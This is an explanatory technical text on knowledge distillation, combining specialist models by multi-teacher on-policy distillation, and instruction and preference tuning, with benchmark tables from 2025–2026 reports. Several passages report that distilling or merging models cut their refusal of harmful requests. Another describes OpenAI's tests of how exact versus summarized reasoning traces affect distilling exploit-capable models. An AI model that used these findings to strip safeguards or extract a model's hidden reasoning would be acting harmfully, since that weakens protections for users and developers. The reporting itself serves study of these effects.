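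A teacher can also be too strong for its student. Busbridge and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens, with many pairings of teacher and student. They fitted a formula for the student's loss, the average −log p on new text, where lower is better:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(L̃_S × d₁))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the number of weights in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. Busbridge and colleagues estimated the remaining constants from their experiments, and the formula matched the results to within about 1%.

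The formula starts with the teacher's loss and adds a penalty for imperfect copying. The last factor in the penalty shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. The factors before it grow as the teacher improves. At first a better teacher helps, because its loss falls by more than the penalty rises. Past some point the penalty rises faster than the loss falls, and a better teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for longer can work as well as a large one. Since the penalty is always positive, the formula can't describe the runs in which a student ended up better than its teacher.

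*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found the same limit on large teachers. When every model was trained on 300 billion tokens, a teacher with 3.8 billion weights produced a student that did better on practical tests than the student of a teacher with 8 billion. Teachers weaker than their students also helped.

Busbridge and colleagues used their formula to work out when distillation beats ordinary training on the same budget. Two conditions have to hold:

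- The student's training budget stays below a threshold, which is higher for larger students. Given enough text and computation, ordinary training always catches up.
- The teacher already exists, or the developer will use it for more than one distillation. A developer who needs only one small model, and has no teacher, should train the small model directly.

Running the teacher also takes computation. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as having it read the token, and the computation for reading is roughly proportional to the model's size. If a teacher with 8 billion weights reads all the text for a student with 1 billion, it uses about 8/3, or 2.7, times as much computation as training the student. Developers can avoid repeating this work by storing the teacher's probabilities and using them for several students.

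A large developer usually meets the second condition, because it has already built the large model as a product. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) compares two models with 1.8 billion weights, one cut from a larger model and distilled, the other trained from scratch. The distilled model did better on most tests and took about 4.5 times less computation to train. But Busbridge and colleagues studied only pretraining on English web text, so their thresholds don't apply to a student that learns from a teacher's worked solutions after pretraining.

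### How close students come to their teachers

Two families of open models from 2025 allow a direct comparison. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1, with 671 billion weights, into existing Llama and Qwen models. Qwen's developers distilled their own small models as described above. They also tested R1 and two of its students for the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, so all these scores come from one place:

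| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 student, Llama 70B | R1 student, Qwen 32B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-14B (student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest math) | 70.0 | 56.3 | 49.6 | 81.5 | 70.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 97.3 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.3 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | 92.9 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 92.7 | 88.6 |
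| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | 82.7 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 78.7 | 71.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.3 | 79.3 | 72.5 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Multi-IF (instructions, 8 languages) | 67.7 | 57.6 | 31.3 | 71.9 | 74.8 |

In reasoning, the students nearly matched their teachers on MATH-500, where every model scored above 94, but fell 11 to 20 points behind on the harder AIME 2025. A developer who published only the MATH-500 results could claim almost no loss. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain even though Qwen's developers averaged 64 attempts at each. The gap for Qwen3-14B also depends on which model was its teacher. The developers name both the 235-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-32B as teachers, and Qwen3-32B scored 72.9 on AIME 2025, only 2.5 points above the student.

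Distilled models seem to lose little factual recall on MMLU-Redux, where their scores fell by about 4 or 5 points. On INCLUDE, the models distilled from R1 lost 15 to 21 points and Qwen3-14B lost 7. The developers used only a tenth of INCLUDE's questions, but the models distilled from R1 also lost 8 to 17 points on a larger set of academic questions in 14 languages. Small models seem to retain common academic facts better than local ones.

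The families differ most in following instructions. Both of R1's students scored below R1, and the Qwen-based one lost more than half its score on Multi-IF. Qwen3-14B scored slightly higher than the larger Qwen3 model on both tests. Its developers distilled ordinary chat answers as well as reasoning, while later results on R1's students suggest that reasoning reduced their attention to the request.

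The difference between the two families is even clearer across languages. Qwen's developers also tested the models on the 2024 AIME problems translated into 55 languages. R1 scored 6 points lower on the translations than on the originals, but its Llama student fell from 70.0 to 29.3 and its Qwen student from 72.6 to 44.6. Qwen3-14B, which is much smaller than either student, fell only from 79.3 to 73.3, so size can't explain the students' larger losses. The most likely reason is that R1's students learned to reason mainly from text in a few languages, and the skill didn't fully carry over to others.

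Most recently, researchers have tried to close the remaining gap by adding a second source of feedback. In *Dr. OPD* (2026), on-policy distillation alone left a 1.7-billion-weight student well short of its 4-billion-weight teacher. The researchers then used the correctness of the student's answers to decide which of the teacher's token scores it should follow most closely. With this change, the student averaged 35.0 on a set of math tests, which was higher than the teacher's score. The student's advantage was in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and it doesn't show that the student knew as much as the teacher.

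### Losses outside the target skill

Comparing a student with its teacher can hide a different loss, because the student may have been better at something before distillation. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, compared chat models with reasoning models that other developers had made from them by distillation. The last column gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused:

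| Model | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | IFEval (instructions) | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 67.1 | 77.3 | 95.0 |
| OpenThinker-32B, made from it | 58.1 | 54.2 | 46.0 |
| s1.1-32B, made from it | 43.8 | 37.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.5 | 89.8 | 95.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, made from it | 71.6 | 76.9 | 89.2 |

Zhao and colleagues highlight s1.1-32B, writing that its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by 47.38%. In their table the drop is larger, from 77.26 to 37.34, or 39.9 points (51.7%). Either drop is far too large to be due to chance.

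Distillation doesn't always cause such a large loss. OpenThinker-32B came from the same chat model and lost 23 points instead of 40, so the choice of training examples or the training itself must matter. R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost 13 points on IFEval, while its knowledge score rose by one. Its starting model was probably better at IFEval than its teacher, R1, which scored 83.3 when Qwen's developers tested it. Learning to reason like R1 was therefore unlikely to improve how well the model followed instructions.

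Zhao and colleagues traced many of the failures to the reasoning, which dealt with the content of a request but neglected its format. In one example, a user asked for an answer ending in an exact phrase. R1-Distill-Llama-70B interpreted the task correctly and planned five suitable steps, but it added an extra "the" to the final sentence and failed the test.

They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, summarize s1.1-32B's reasoning, and gave s1.1-32B the summary before it wrote its answer. This raised its IFEval score to about 60. More than half of the lost points were therefore a problem of execution that running the model differently could fix, although GPT-4o's help may account for part of the gain. The remaining 17 points could be a more lasting loss.

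Long reasoning may be part of the cause, but the evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues write that answers that got worse consistently had longer reasoning than those that improved. Their IFEval figures show this pattern for s1.1-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, but the two OpenThinker models they tested had longer reasoning for the answers that improved.

Refusals drop because distillation transfers what the training examples contain, and worked math solutions contain few refusals. A student can learn a teacher's skill without learning its tendency to refuse, and fine-tuning on such examples can also weaken the tendency to refuse that the student had before.

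### From copying style to copying reasoning

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on answers from ChatGPT and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters at first judged the imitations to be about as good as ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, the imitations improved little over their starting models unless the training examples covered the task closely. They had learned to sound confident and well organized, which is easy to pick up from finished answers, but not to get the answers right.

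R1's students had nearly the opposite profile. The one with 32 billion weights came close to R1 in mathematics but remained far behind it as an assistant. On AIME 2024, it scored 72.6, compared with 79.8 for R1 and 18.9 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model more than twice its size. A change of style could not produce that lead over the chat model. On Arena-Hard, which measures how well answers to general requests match human preferences, the student scored 60.8 and R1 scored 92.3.

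The training material explains much of this change. A reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer, shows the student how to break up a problem, check a step and abandon a bad idea, which a finished answer alone does not. The student can then use these methods on new problems. Some of the gain also comes from the extra computation the student uses for each answer, because it has learned to write at length before answering. The earlier finding still applies to the breadth of a student's knowledge. Training on traces about mathematics improves mathematics, but R1's students show that little of this improvement may carry over to other languages or other kinds of request.

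Developers of closed models now usually hide the full reasoning traces and show users a summary. OpenAI tested how much this matters for distillation in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). A model of the GPT-6 Astra class carried out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one starting model, one on the exact reasoning traces and the other on only the summaries that users see. Both copies then went through a short round of reinforcement learning.

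The scores below, in percent, appear in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is another security test. Each student could use up to about 520,000 tokens of reasoning:

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
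| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries in all four comparisons. But when OpenAI limited reasoning to about 16,000 tokens after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0 to 13.6. A student that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens before it finishes. Testing only at this limit would have given the wrong answer about which student was more capable.

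Reinforcement learning widened the gap on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8 points but narrowed it on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8, so the effect of a longer round is hard to predict. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) found that approximate traces can lead to equal gains in reasoning once the student has trained further. Exact traces are clearly a better starting point, but their advantage may be temporary if the developer can run enough reinforcement learning.

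### Which released models are distilled

Developers commonly distill their own models. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Black Forest Labs distilled its best image generator into smaller open versions. Developers who release weights often describe the process. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the small models learned from large ones. In *Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) name the two larger Mistral models they distilled their own from.

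Companies that sell access to closed models seldom give this information. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which are cheaper than GPT-6 Astra and, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026), less powerful. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that OpenAI described their training as using "similar methods" to Astra's, which could mean that the small models learned from Astra's outputs or that they went through the same steps separately. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises the next version as having "near-Astra intelligence" for coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. Those are the abilities a developer would choose to transfer, so near-equality on them is only weak evidence that Sol also comes close to Astra on regional facts or less common languages.

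A yes or no from the developer might not settle whether a small model was distilled. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* distinguishes transferring a particular skill from using a strong model throughout post-training to write answers, compare them or check solutions. A small model could depend on a larger one at every stage without training on the larger model's probabilities, and its developer could reasonably describe it as distilled or not.

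## Combining several specialist models into one

A developer can also use distillation to combine several models of the same size. It copies one checkpoint, post-trains each copy for a single domain, such as mathematics, programming or conversation, and then trains one student to match all the specialists. The student usually starts from the same checkpoint as the specialists. The developer normally releases only the student, so wherever the student is worse than a specialist, the developer has a better model than the public does.

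The approach became common in 2026. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers trained a student on its own answers, with specialists as teachers. The developers of MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash instead fine-tuned a student on answers the specialists had written.

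### Why developers train specialists separately

In *Motif 3* (2026), Motif Technologies describes reinforcement learning on tasks from 13 domains, each with its own way of checking answers. A program can check most math answers immediately, but an agent may work in a terminal for up to an hour before there is anything to check. Mixing unrelated rewards in one run also makes it harder to keep problems in one domain from affecting the others. Motif Technologies therefore grouped the domains into six separate runs, and made a seventh specialist, for software engineering, by fine-tuning. Separate runs also let teams work in parallel.

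Combining specialists may not produce better scores than training one model on all the tasks. Xie and colleagues also trained a single model with 8 billion weights on mathematics, instruction following and agent tasks together, and it recovered 102% of the specialists' gains. The main advantage of specialists may therefore be that they make the work easier to organize. That matters more to a large developer, which may have dozens of specialists instead of three.

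### How the student learns from several teachers

The usual method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which each prompt is matched to a specialist that acts as the teacher. The student writes an answer to each prompt. The programming specialist is the teacher for programming problems, and the math specialist is the teacher for math problems in the same batch. Training lowers the reverse KL divergence between the student's and the chosen specialist's next-token probabilities, averaged over every position in the answers. The basic method doesn't check whether the answers are right.

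MOPD works best when the student and the specialist already favor similar tokens. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures this similarity by taking each model's 32 most likely next tokens at the same point in the student's answer and counting how many appear on both lists. An overlap of 75% means 24 shared tokens.

Low overlap slows learning because reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability. One training step raises a token's score in proportion to

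s × (KL − ln(s/t))

where s and t are the student's and the specialist's probabilities for that token, and KL is the reverse KL at that position. Suppose the specialist gives token A 40% and token B 60%. If the student gives B 30%, this expression is 0.26 for B. If the student gives B only 0.1%, it is 0.007, about 36 times smaller, although the student is now much further from the specialist. The student hardly ever writes B, so it gets little encouragement to start. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) suggests another cause. When the student's text is unlike anything the specialist would write, the specialist's probabilities may themselves be less reliable.

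The way a developer trains its specialists may affect how easily a student learns from them. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Train4Merge*, made two specialists for operating phone apps from a model that succeeded in 17.7% of attempts. Fine-tuning on examples raised this to 22.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 23.4%. The fine-tuned specialist's student reached 19.9%, while the reinforcement-learning specialist's student reached 24.2%. That gap is only 15 successes in 351 attempts each, which is weak evidence by itself, but smaller differences in geometry and in locating items on a screen also favored reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had changed the specialist's weights less than fine-tuning had, and that specialist's overlap with its student rose faster early in the student's training.

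### Six specialists and one student

Liang and colleagues, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou and several universities, tested what happens when specialists have moved far from their starting point. Their student was an in-house model with 35 billion weights, made from a Qwen model by further pretraining. They gave six copies of it large-scale fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and then tried to combine them in one model of the same size, both with plain MOPD and with their own recipe:

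| Capability | Student at the start | Specialist | Plain MOPD | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 71.70 | 75.73 | 73.37 | 75.60 |
| Perception | 59.30 | 61.63 | 60.68 | 62.90 |
| Agentic business tasks | 72.90 | 74.56 | 69.26 | 74.30 |
| Business understanding | 76.94 | 81.33 | 81.51 | 80.90 |
| General reasoning | 75.26 | 79.22 | 75.87 | 78.90 |
| Domain reasoning | 64.50 | 69.57 | 66.34 | 68.80 |
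| Average | 70.10 | 73.67 | 71.17 | 73.57 |

The recovery rate is the share of the specialists' lead that the student gained. For the full recipe it is

(73.57 − 70.10) / (73.67 − 70.10) = 3.47 / 3.57 = 97.2%

or 97.0% with unrounded averages, the figure that Liang and colleagues report. Plain MOPD gained 1.07 of the 3.57 points, or 30.0%.

The 97.0% counts the 1.27 points by which the student beat its specialist in perception. Across the other five capabilities, the student recovered 90% of the lead and scored 0.13 to 0.77 points below Kuaishou's specialists. Four of the six capabilities were measured only on Kuaishou's internal tests, which outsiders can't repeat.

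Plain MOPD lowered the student's score on agentic business tasks by 3.64 points from its level before training, even though those tasks accounted for the largest share of the training signal. Their share was largest because plain MOPD averages the loss over all tokens, so long answers count for more, and the student's agentic answers ran to about 5,400 tokens, compared with 1,100 for perception.

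The full recipe makes four main changes. Together they brought recovery to 91.3%, before a final refinement. Liang and colleagues then undid the changes one at a time:

- The student starts from the average of its own weights and those of all six specialists. This raised the overlap in general reasoning from 68.8% to 75.3%. Starting from the original student cut recovery to 71.4%.
- Training uses prompts that a specialist handles better than the original student did. Random prompts cut recovery to 77.4%, although the loss fell further and the overlap rose higher.
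- Every specialist counts equally, however long its answers are. Averaging over all tokens cut recovery to 60.7%.
- A frozen copy of the averaged model serves as an extra teacher on prompts that the original student could already answer. Without it, recovery fell to 60.8%, because the student drifted away from what it already knew.

The choice of reverse KL mattered even more. With forward KL, recovery was only 44.6%.

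General reasoning still lagged after this stage, so Liang and colleagues averaged the reasoning specialist into the student again and trained for ten more updates. General reasoning rose from 76.76 to 78.90, but business understanding and domain reasoning each fell by almost a point. The refinement took 35 GPU-hours, on top of 550 for the main stage.

Another test of the recipe used public models and data, with five specialists made from a 4-billion-weight model. The specialists' average lead was much larger in this test, 71.0 to 44.1, which makes the recovery rate less sensitive to small errors. The recipe recovered 97.5% of that lead, compared with 94.1% for the best earlier method. Quoting only the overall rate would hide a loss in medicine, where the specialist scored 80.7 on exam questions and the student scored 77.3. The student did better than the tool-use specialist, 69.3 to 66.7.

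### When specialists collapse and students overtake them

A narrow specialist can lose a lot outside its own domain. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, combined five specialists that had all started from one model for text and images. The table leaves out the separate rows for the document and screen specialists, which had broader training. Spatial tasks are the kind a robot might need, such as judging where objects are:

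| Model | Science and math | Questions about images | Documents and charts | Locating items on a screen | Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.3 | 58.2 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Science specialist | 72.9 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 15.9 | 51.5 |
| Image-question specialist | 63.1 | 66.4 | 56.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 |
| Spatial specialist | 50.6 | 58.4 | 72.1 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| Best specialist in each domain | 72.9 | 66.4 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 56.0 |
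| Merged weights | 67.5 | 62.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 54.3 |
| Merged weights, then MOPD | 71.0 | 64.9 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 57.1 |

The science specialist gained almost 15 points in its own domain and lost 35 at locating items on a screen. A drop that steep could come partly from the model giving answers in the wrong format. Either way, the specialist would make a poor general assistant, and its high science score is weak evidence of how the model that a developer would release would perform.

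Merging the five sets of weights repaired most of this damage without training, and a short round of MOPD then improved every domain. In the spatial domain, the final student scored 57.1 and the specialist 56.0, a larger gap than the 0.7 points between repeated tests of one model. Other specialists had beaten the spatial one on some of that domain's tests, and the merged weights kept part of their advantage. MOPD then added the spatial specialist's own strengths. In the other four domains, the student remained 1.4 to 1.9 points behind the best specialist.

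In *Latent-MOPD*, Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect with models of 1.5 billion weights. Their student learned from three specialists of its own size, in math, code and logic. It began by copying the specialists' internal states in the last three layers, then gradually switched to copying their token probabilities. It beat the best of the three on five of nine tests. On a set of short programming problems, it scored 65.7 and the code specialist scored 62.0. But on the AIME 2024 math contest it scored 50.8, below the math specialist's 56.5.

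The student's size still limits its performance. When Fang and colleagues used teachers with 7 billion weights, their main version of the student scored 57.9 on the same programming problems, while the best teacher scored 83.7. A student can realistically beat a teacher mainly when it is as large as the teacher and several teachers have useful skills to teach it.

### What developers of released models report

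Few developers publish enough to compare a released model with its specialists. Reflection does so in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is an open model with 501 billion weights, and Reflection combined it from two specialists. The agentic one learned reasoning, programming and tool use, while the alignment one learned conversation, instruction following and safety. Reflection sent programming tasks only to the agentic specialist and safety tasks only to the alignment specialist. For instruction following and long documents, it picked one of the two at random for each answer. These are some of the scores:

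| Test | Agentic specialist | Alignment specialist | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| Terminal-Bench (terminal tasks) | 77.7 | – | 80.1 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 36.1 | – | 35.2 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts and admitting ignorance) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

Beam's clearest regression is on DeepSWE, where it scored 3.2 points below the internal specialist. But it scored 4.9 points above the specialist on SWE-Bench Pro, which also tests programming, so these results don't show a general loss in programming. Specializing also had a downside, since the agentic specialist was far worse with long documents than the alignment specialist. Beam retained the alignment specialist's better performance.

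Combining the models also made Beam less cautious. During MOPD, its refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%.

Reflection also looked for a failure it calls "split-braining", in which a merged model behaves like one specialist or the other depending on how a prompt looks. It put hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations, and Beam reasoned about as well as before. But while building these tests, Reflection found that models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format.

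NVIDIA combined more specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra, including ones for software engineering, office work, web search, chat and resisting instructions hidden in documents. It ran two rounds of MOPD and made some of the second round's specialists from the first round's student. The specialists could score well above the model they started from. On Apex Shortlist, a set of hard math problems, the reasoning specialist scored 85.4, while the student scored 68.9 before learning from it.

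NVIDIA's first attempts at combining these models worked poorly because teams had built the student and many of the specialists in parallel with different fine-tuning data. It solved this by briefly fine-tuning the student on each specialist's kind of data before MOPD. NVIDIA reports that this caused small losses in unrelated domains, which MOPD then repaired. It also used an earlier checkpoint as a teacher in areas that no specialist covered.

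The published results for Motif 3 compare the finished model with other developers' models but not with its own seven specialists, so they don't show how much it lost. Motif Technologies used a less compute-intensive form of MOPD, which scores only the token the student wrote instead of every possible token. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, a similar shortcut cut recovery from 91.3% to 72.6%. Chang and colleagues found that it gained 0.5 points, while fuller comparisons gained about 2. A shortfall is therefore plausible for Motif 3, but its specialists and training differ too much from those in the experiments to estimate its size.

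Models released together can also differ in whether they go through this step. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Super learned from several specialists in two rounds of MOPD, while Lightning had no MOPD training.

### Choosing a method

The method that needs the least compute is to average the specialists' weights, or to add up their changes to the starting model. This takes minutes on an ordinary processor, but the models must share an architecture and usually a starting checkpoint. Results vary widely. With three specialists made from Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues' best merge recovered about 99% of the gains, though merging did worse with smaller models. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, plain averaging recovered 24% and the best merging method 42%. The averaged model scored lower than the starting student on general reasoning and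 agentic tasks.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, take more care over how the weights combine, still without training. Most of a model's layers multiply a list of numbers x by a table of weights W. For each such table, the method finds the W that minimizes

Σ_d average of ‖Wx − W_d x‖²

where W_d is the table of specialist d and x covers the inputs that this specialist meets while reading its own answers. The new table thus stays as close as possible to each specialist's behavior on that specialist's own kind of text. There is an exact solution, so a few GPU-hours per specialist are enough.

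Yang and colleagues fused a math specialist and a code specialist, each with 7 billion weights. The fused model averaged 61.1 over seven tests, compared with 59.8 for the math specialist and 53.6 for the code specialist. Measured against the relevant specialist on each test, which is a better comparison, it recovered about 94% of the gains. On AIME 2025 it scored 38.3, below the math specialist's 43.3. The result also depended on excluding a few of the math specialist's answers that repeated themselves up to the length limit and made up a large share of the tokens. With those included, the method did no better on AIME 2025 than adding together the two specialists' weight changes. So far the evidence for this method comes from only two specialists, both trained by reinforcement learning.

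Offline distillation fine-tunes the student on answers that the specialists already wrote, usually only the correct ones. The developer can reuse those answers, and training an agent this way doesn't require a live environment. Xie and colleagues found that offline distillation matched MOPD's accuracy in the specialists' domains, while MOPD took 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours to train. When they retested four published comparisons and tuned the offline fine-tuning better, most of MOPD's reported advantage disappeared.

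In some of Xie and colleagues' tests, MOPD protected other abilities better than fine-tuning did. After they combined math, instruction and agent specialists in Qwen3-8B, the average score outside those domains fell by 3.0 points with fine-tuning and by 0.8 with MOPD.

Liang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about offline distillation, which recovered only 10.7% in their experiment. One likely reason is that their specialists had been heavily fine-tuned and were further from the student. Another is that Liang and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, for every method. Xie and colleagues found that offline methods needed a rate about five times higher than MOPD did, and the rate alone could change a fine-tuned student's score by up to 11.3 points. Offline distillation may therefore be able to recover much more than 10.7%.

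MOPD has the strongest results for specialists that have moved far from the student, but plain MOPD recovered less for these specialists than the best merging method, so it needs a good starting point. Chang and colleagues started from merged weights. Reflection first fine-tuned Beam's student on both specialists' data and on answers the specialists had written. This alone didn't match the specialists, so Reflection used MOPD to close the rest of the gap. Liang and colleagues advise checking the overlap before choosing a starting point, because averaging can also lower it, as it did for a finance specialist in their public test.

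## Instruction tuning and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training adjust the same weights that a base model uses for facts, languages and reasoning. A model can therefore lose some abilities while it learns to be helpful.

### How each method changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining loss to example answers. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

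loss = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is summed over the tokens in the answer, not the prompt. Suppose an example answers a question with "Canberra", and the model gave that token a probability of 20%. A training step raises that probability and takes probability away from the other tokens, including "The", which could have begun an equally good answer. The loss also doesn't measure performance on tasks outside the examples. The same weights may help the model translate French and choose how to begin an English answer. If changing them lowers the loss on the English answers, training will change them even if the model gets worse at translating French.

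RLHF starts from a fine-tuned model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers to each. A reward model then learned to give every answer a score r that predicts these choices:

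P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that a contractor prefers answer A. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise

average of [r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The second term averages out to the KL divergence between the two, so the model pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. β sets the size of the penalty.

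For each prompt, the objective is highest when each answer's probability is proportional to π_SFT(y|x) × e^(r/β). Suppose the fine-tuned model gives two answers 60% and 40% of the time, and the first answer's reward r is one point higher. With β = 2, the best probabilities are 71% and 29%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.5, they are 92% and 8%. RLHF therefore makes a model more likely to give the answers people prefer, even when the preference is slight.

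DPO gets a similar effect without a reward model. Each training example has a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − ln(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u), p is the model in training and p₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. At the start both ratios are 1, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket equals ln 4. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. Only the difference between the two answers matters, so the loss can fall even when both become less likely.

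Unlike supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO penalize differences between the model and its starting point, but only on the prompts in the training set. If that set has no translation prompts, the penalty does not directly protect the model's ability to translate.

### The alignment tax in InstructGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. In tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should use only the text supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

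RLHF also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, an effect Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They name SQuAD and DROP, which test reading; HellaSwag, which tests whether a model picks a sensible continuation; and a French-to-English translation test. These benchmarks covered a small part of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%, so a model could get worse at classification and question answering and still please most customers.

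To reduce these performance losses, OpenAI added a third term to the objective, γ × the average of ln π(z), where z is text from the pretraining data. This trained the model on ordinary text prediction while it learned from the reward. Performance improved on all the affected benchmarks. HellaSwag scores rose above GPT-3's, but scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation remained below. Contractors liked the answers about as much as before.

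Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. As OpenAI raised the penalty's coefficient, β, the reward fell considerably, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 instead of the fine-tuned model as the reference made little difference. The penalty probably helped less because it applied only to answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining text covered a much wider range of material.

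Ouyang and colleagues argued that losing a few benchmark points can matter for safety. If alignment makes a model noticeably less able, people who need the lost ability have a reason to use an unaligned model instead.

A year later, OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" showed that the model's average exam score was nearly the same before and after RLHF, but its calibration was much worse afterwards, meaning that its confidence had become a much poorer guide to whether it was right.

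### Tuning an assistant again

Many companies start from a released assistant and train it further for their own field. Thede and colleagues, most of whom work at or with Thomson Reuters, used their test suite, CapTrack, to measure what models lose in this training. They trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical material. The fine-tuning set had 60,000 examples, half of them from the target field. The preference set had 126,000 examples, 40% of them from that field. Each model went through its training set once.

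CapTrack combines 28 existing benchmarks and reports each change relative to the model's own earlier score, so a fall from 80 to 72 counts as −10%. All seven models were already assistants before the experiment began, so the results show the capability lost through further tuning, not the alignment tax on a base model.

Fine-tuning did far more damage than DPO. In the main runs it also used a learning rate five times as high, so Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of examples, mix of fields, learning rate and batch size. They report a loss of 12.66% for fine-tuning, and average losses of 2.43% and 2.71% for DPO in the two set-ups. Their appendix describes the fine-tuning loss as "up to" about 12.7%, so the 12.66% may be closer to a worst case than to an average. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the method matters, not only the data.

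The averages hide large differences between model families. These are the changes after fine-tuning on legal material, in percent:

| What CapTrack measured | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Covering the main points of a good answer | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Length and elaboration | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |

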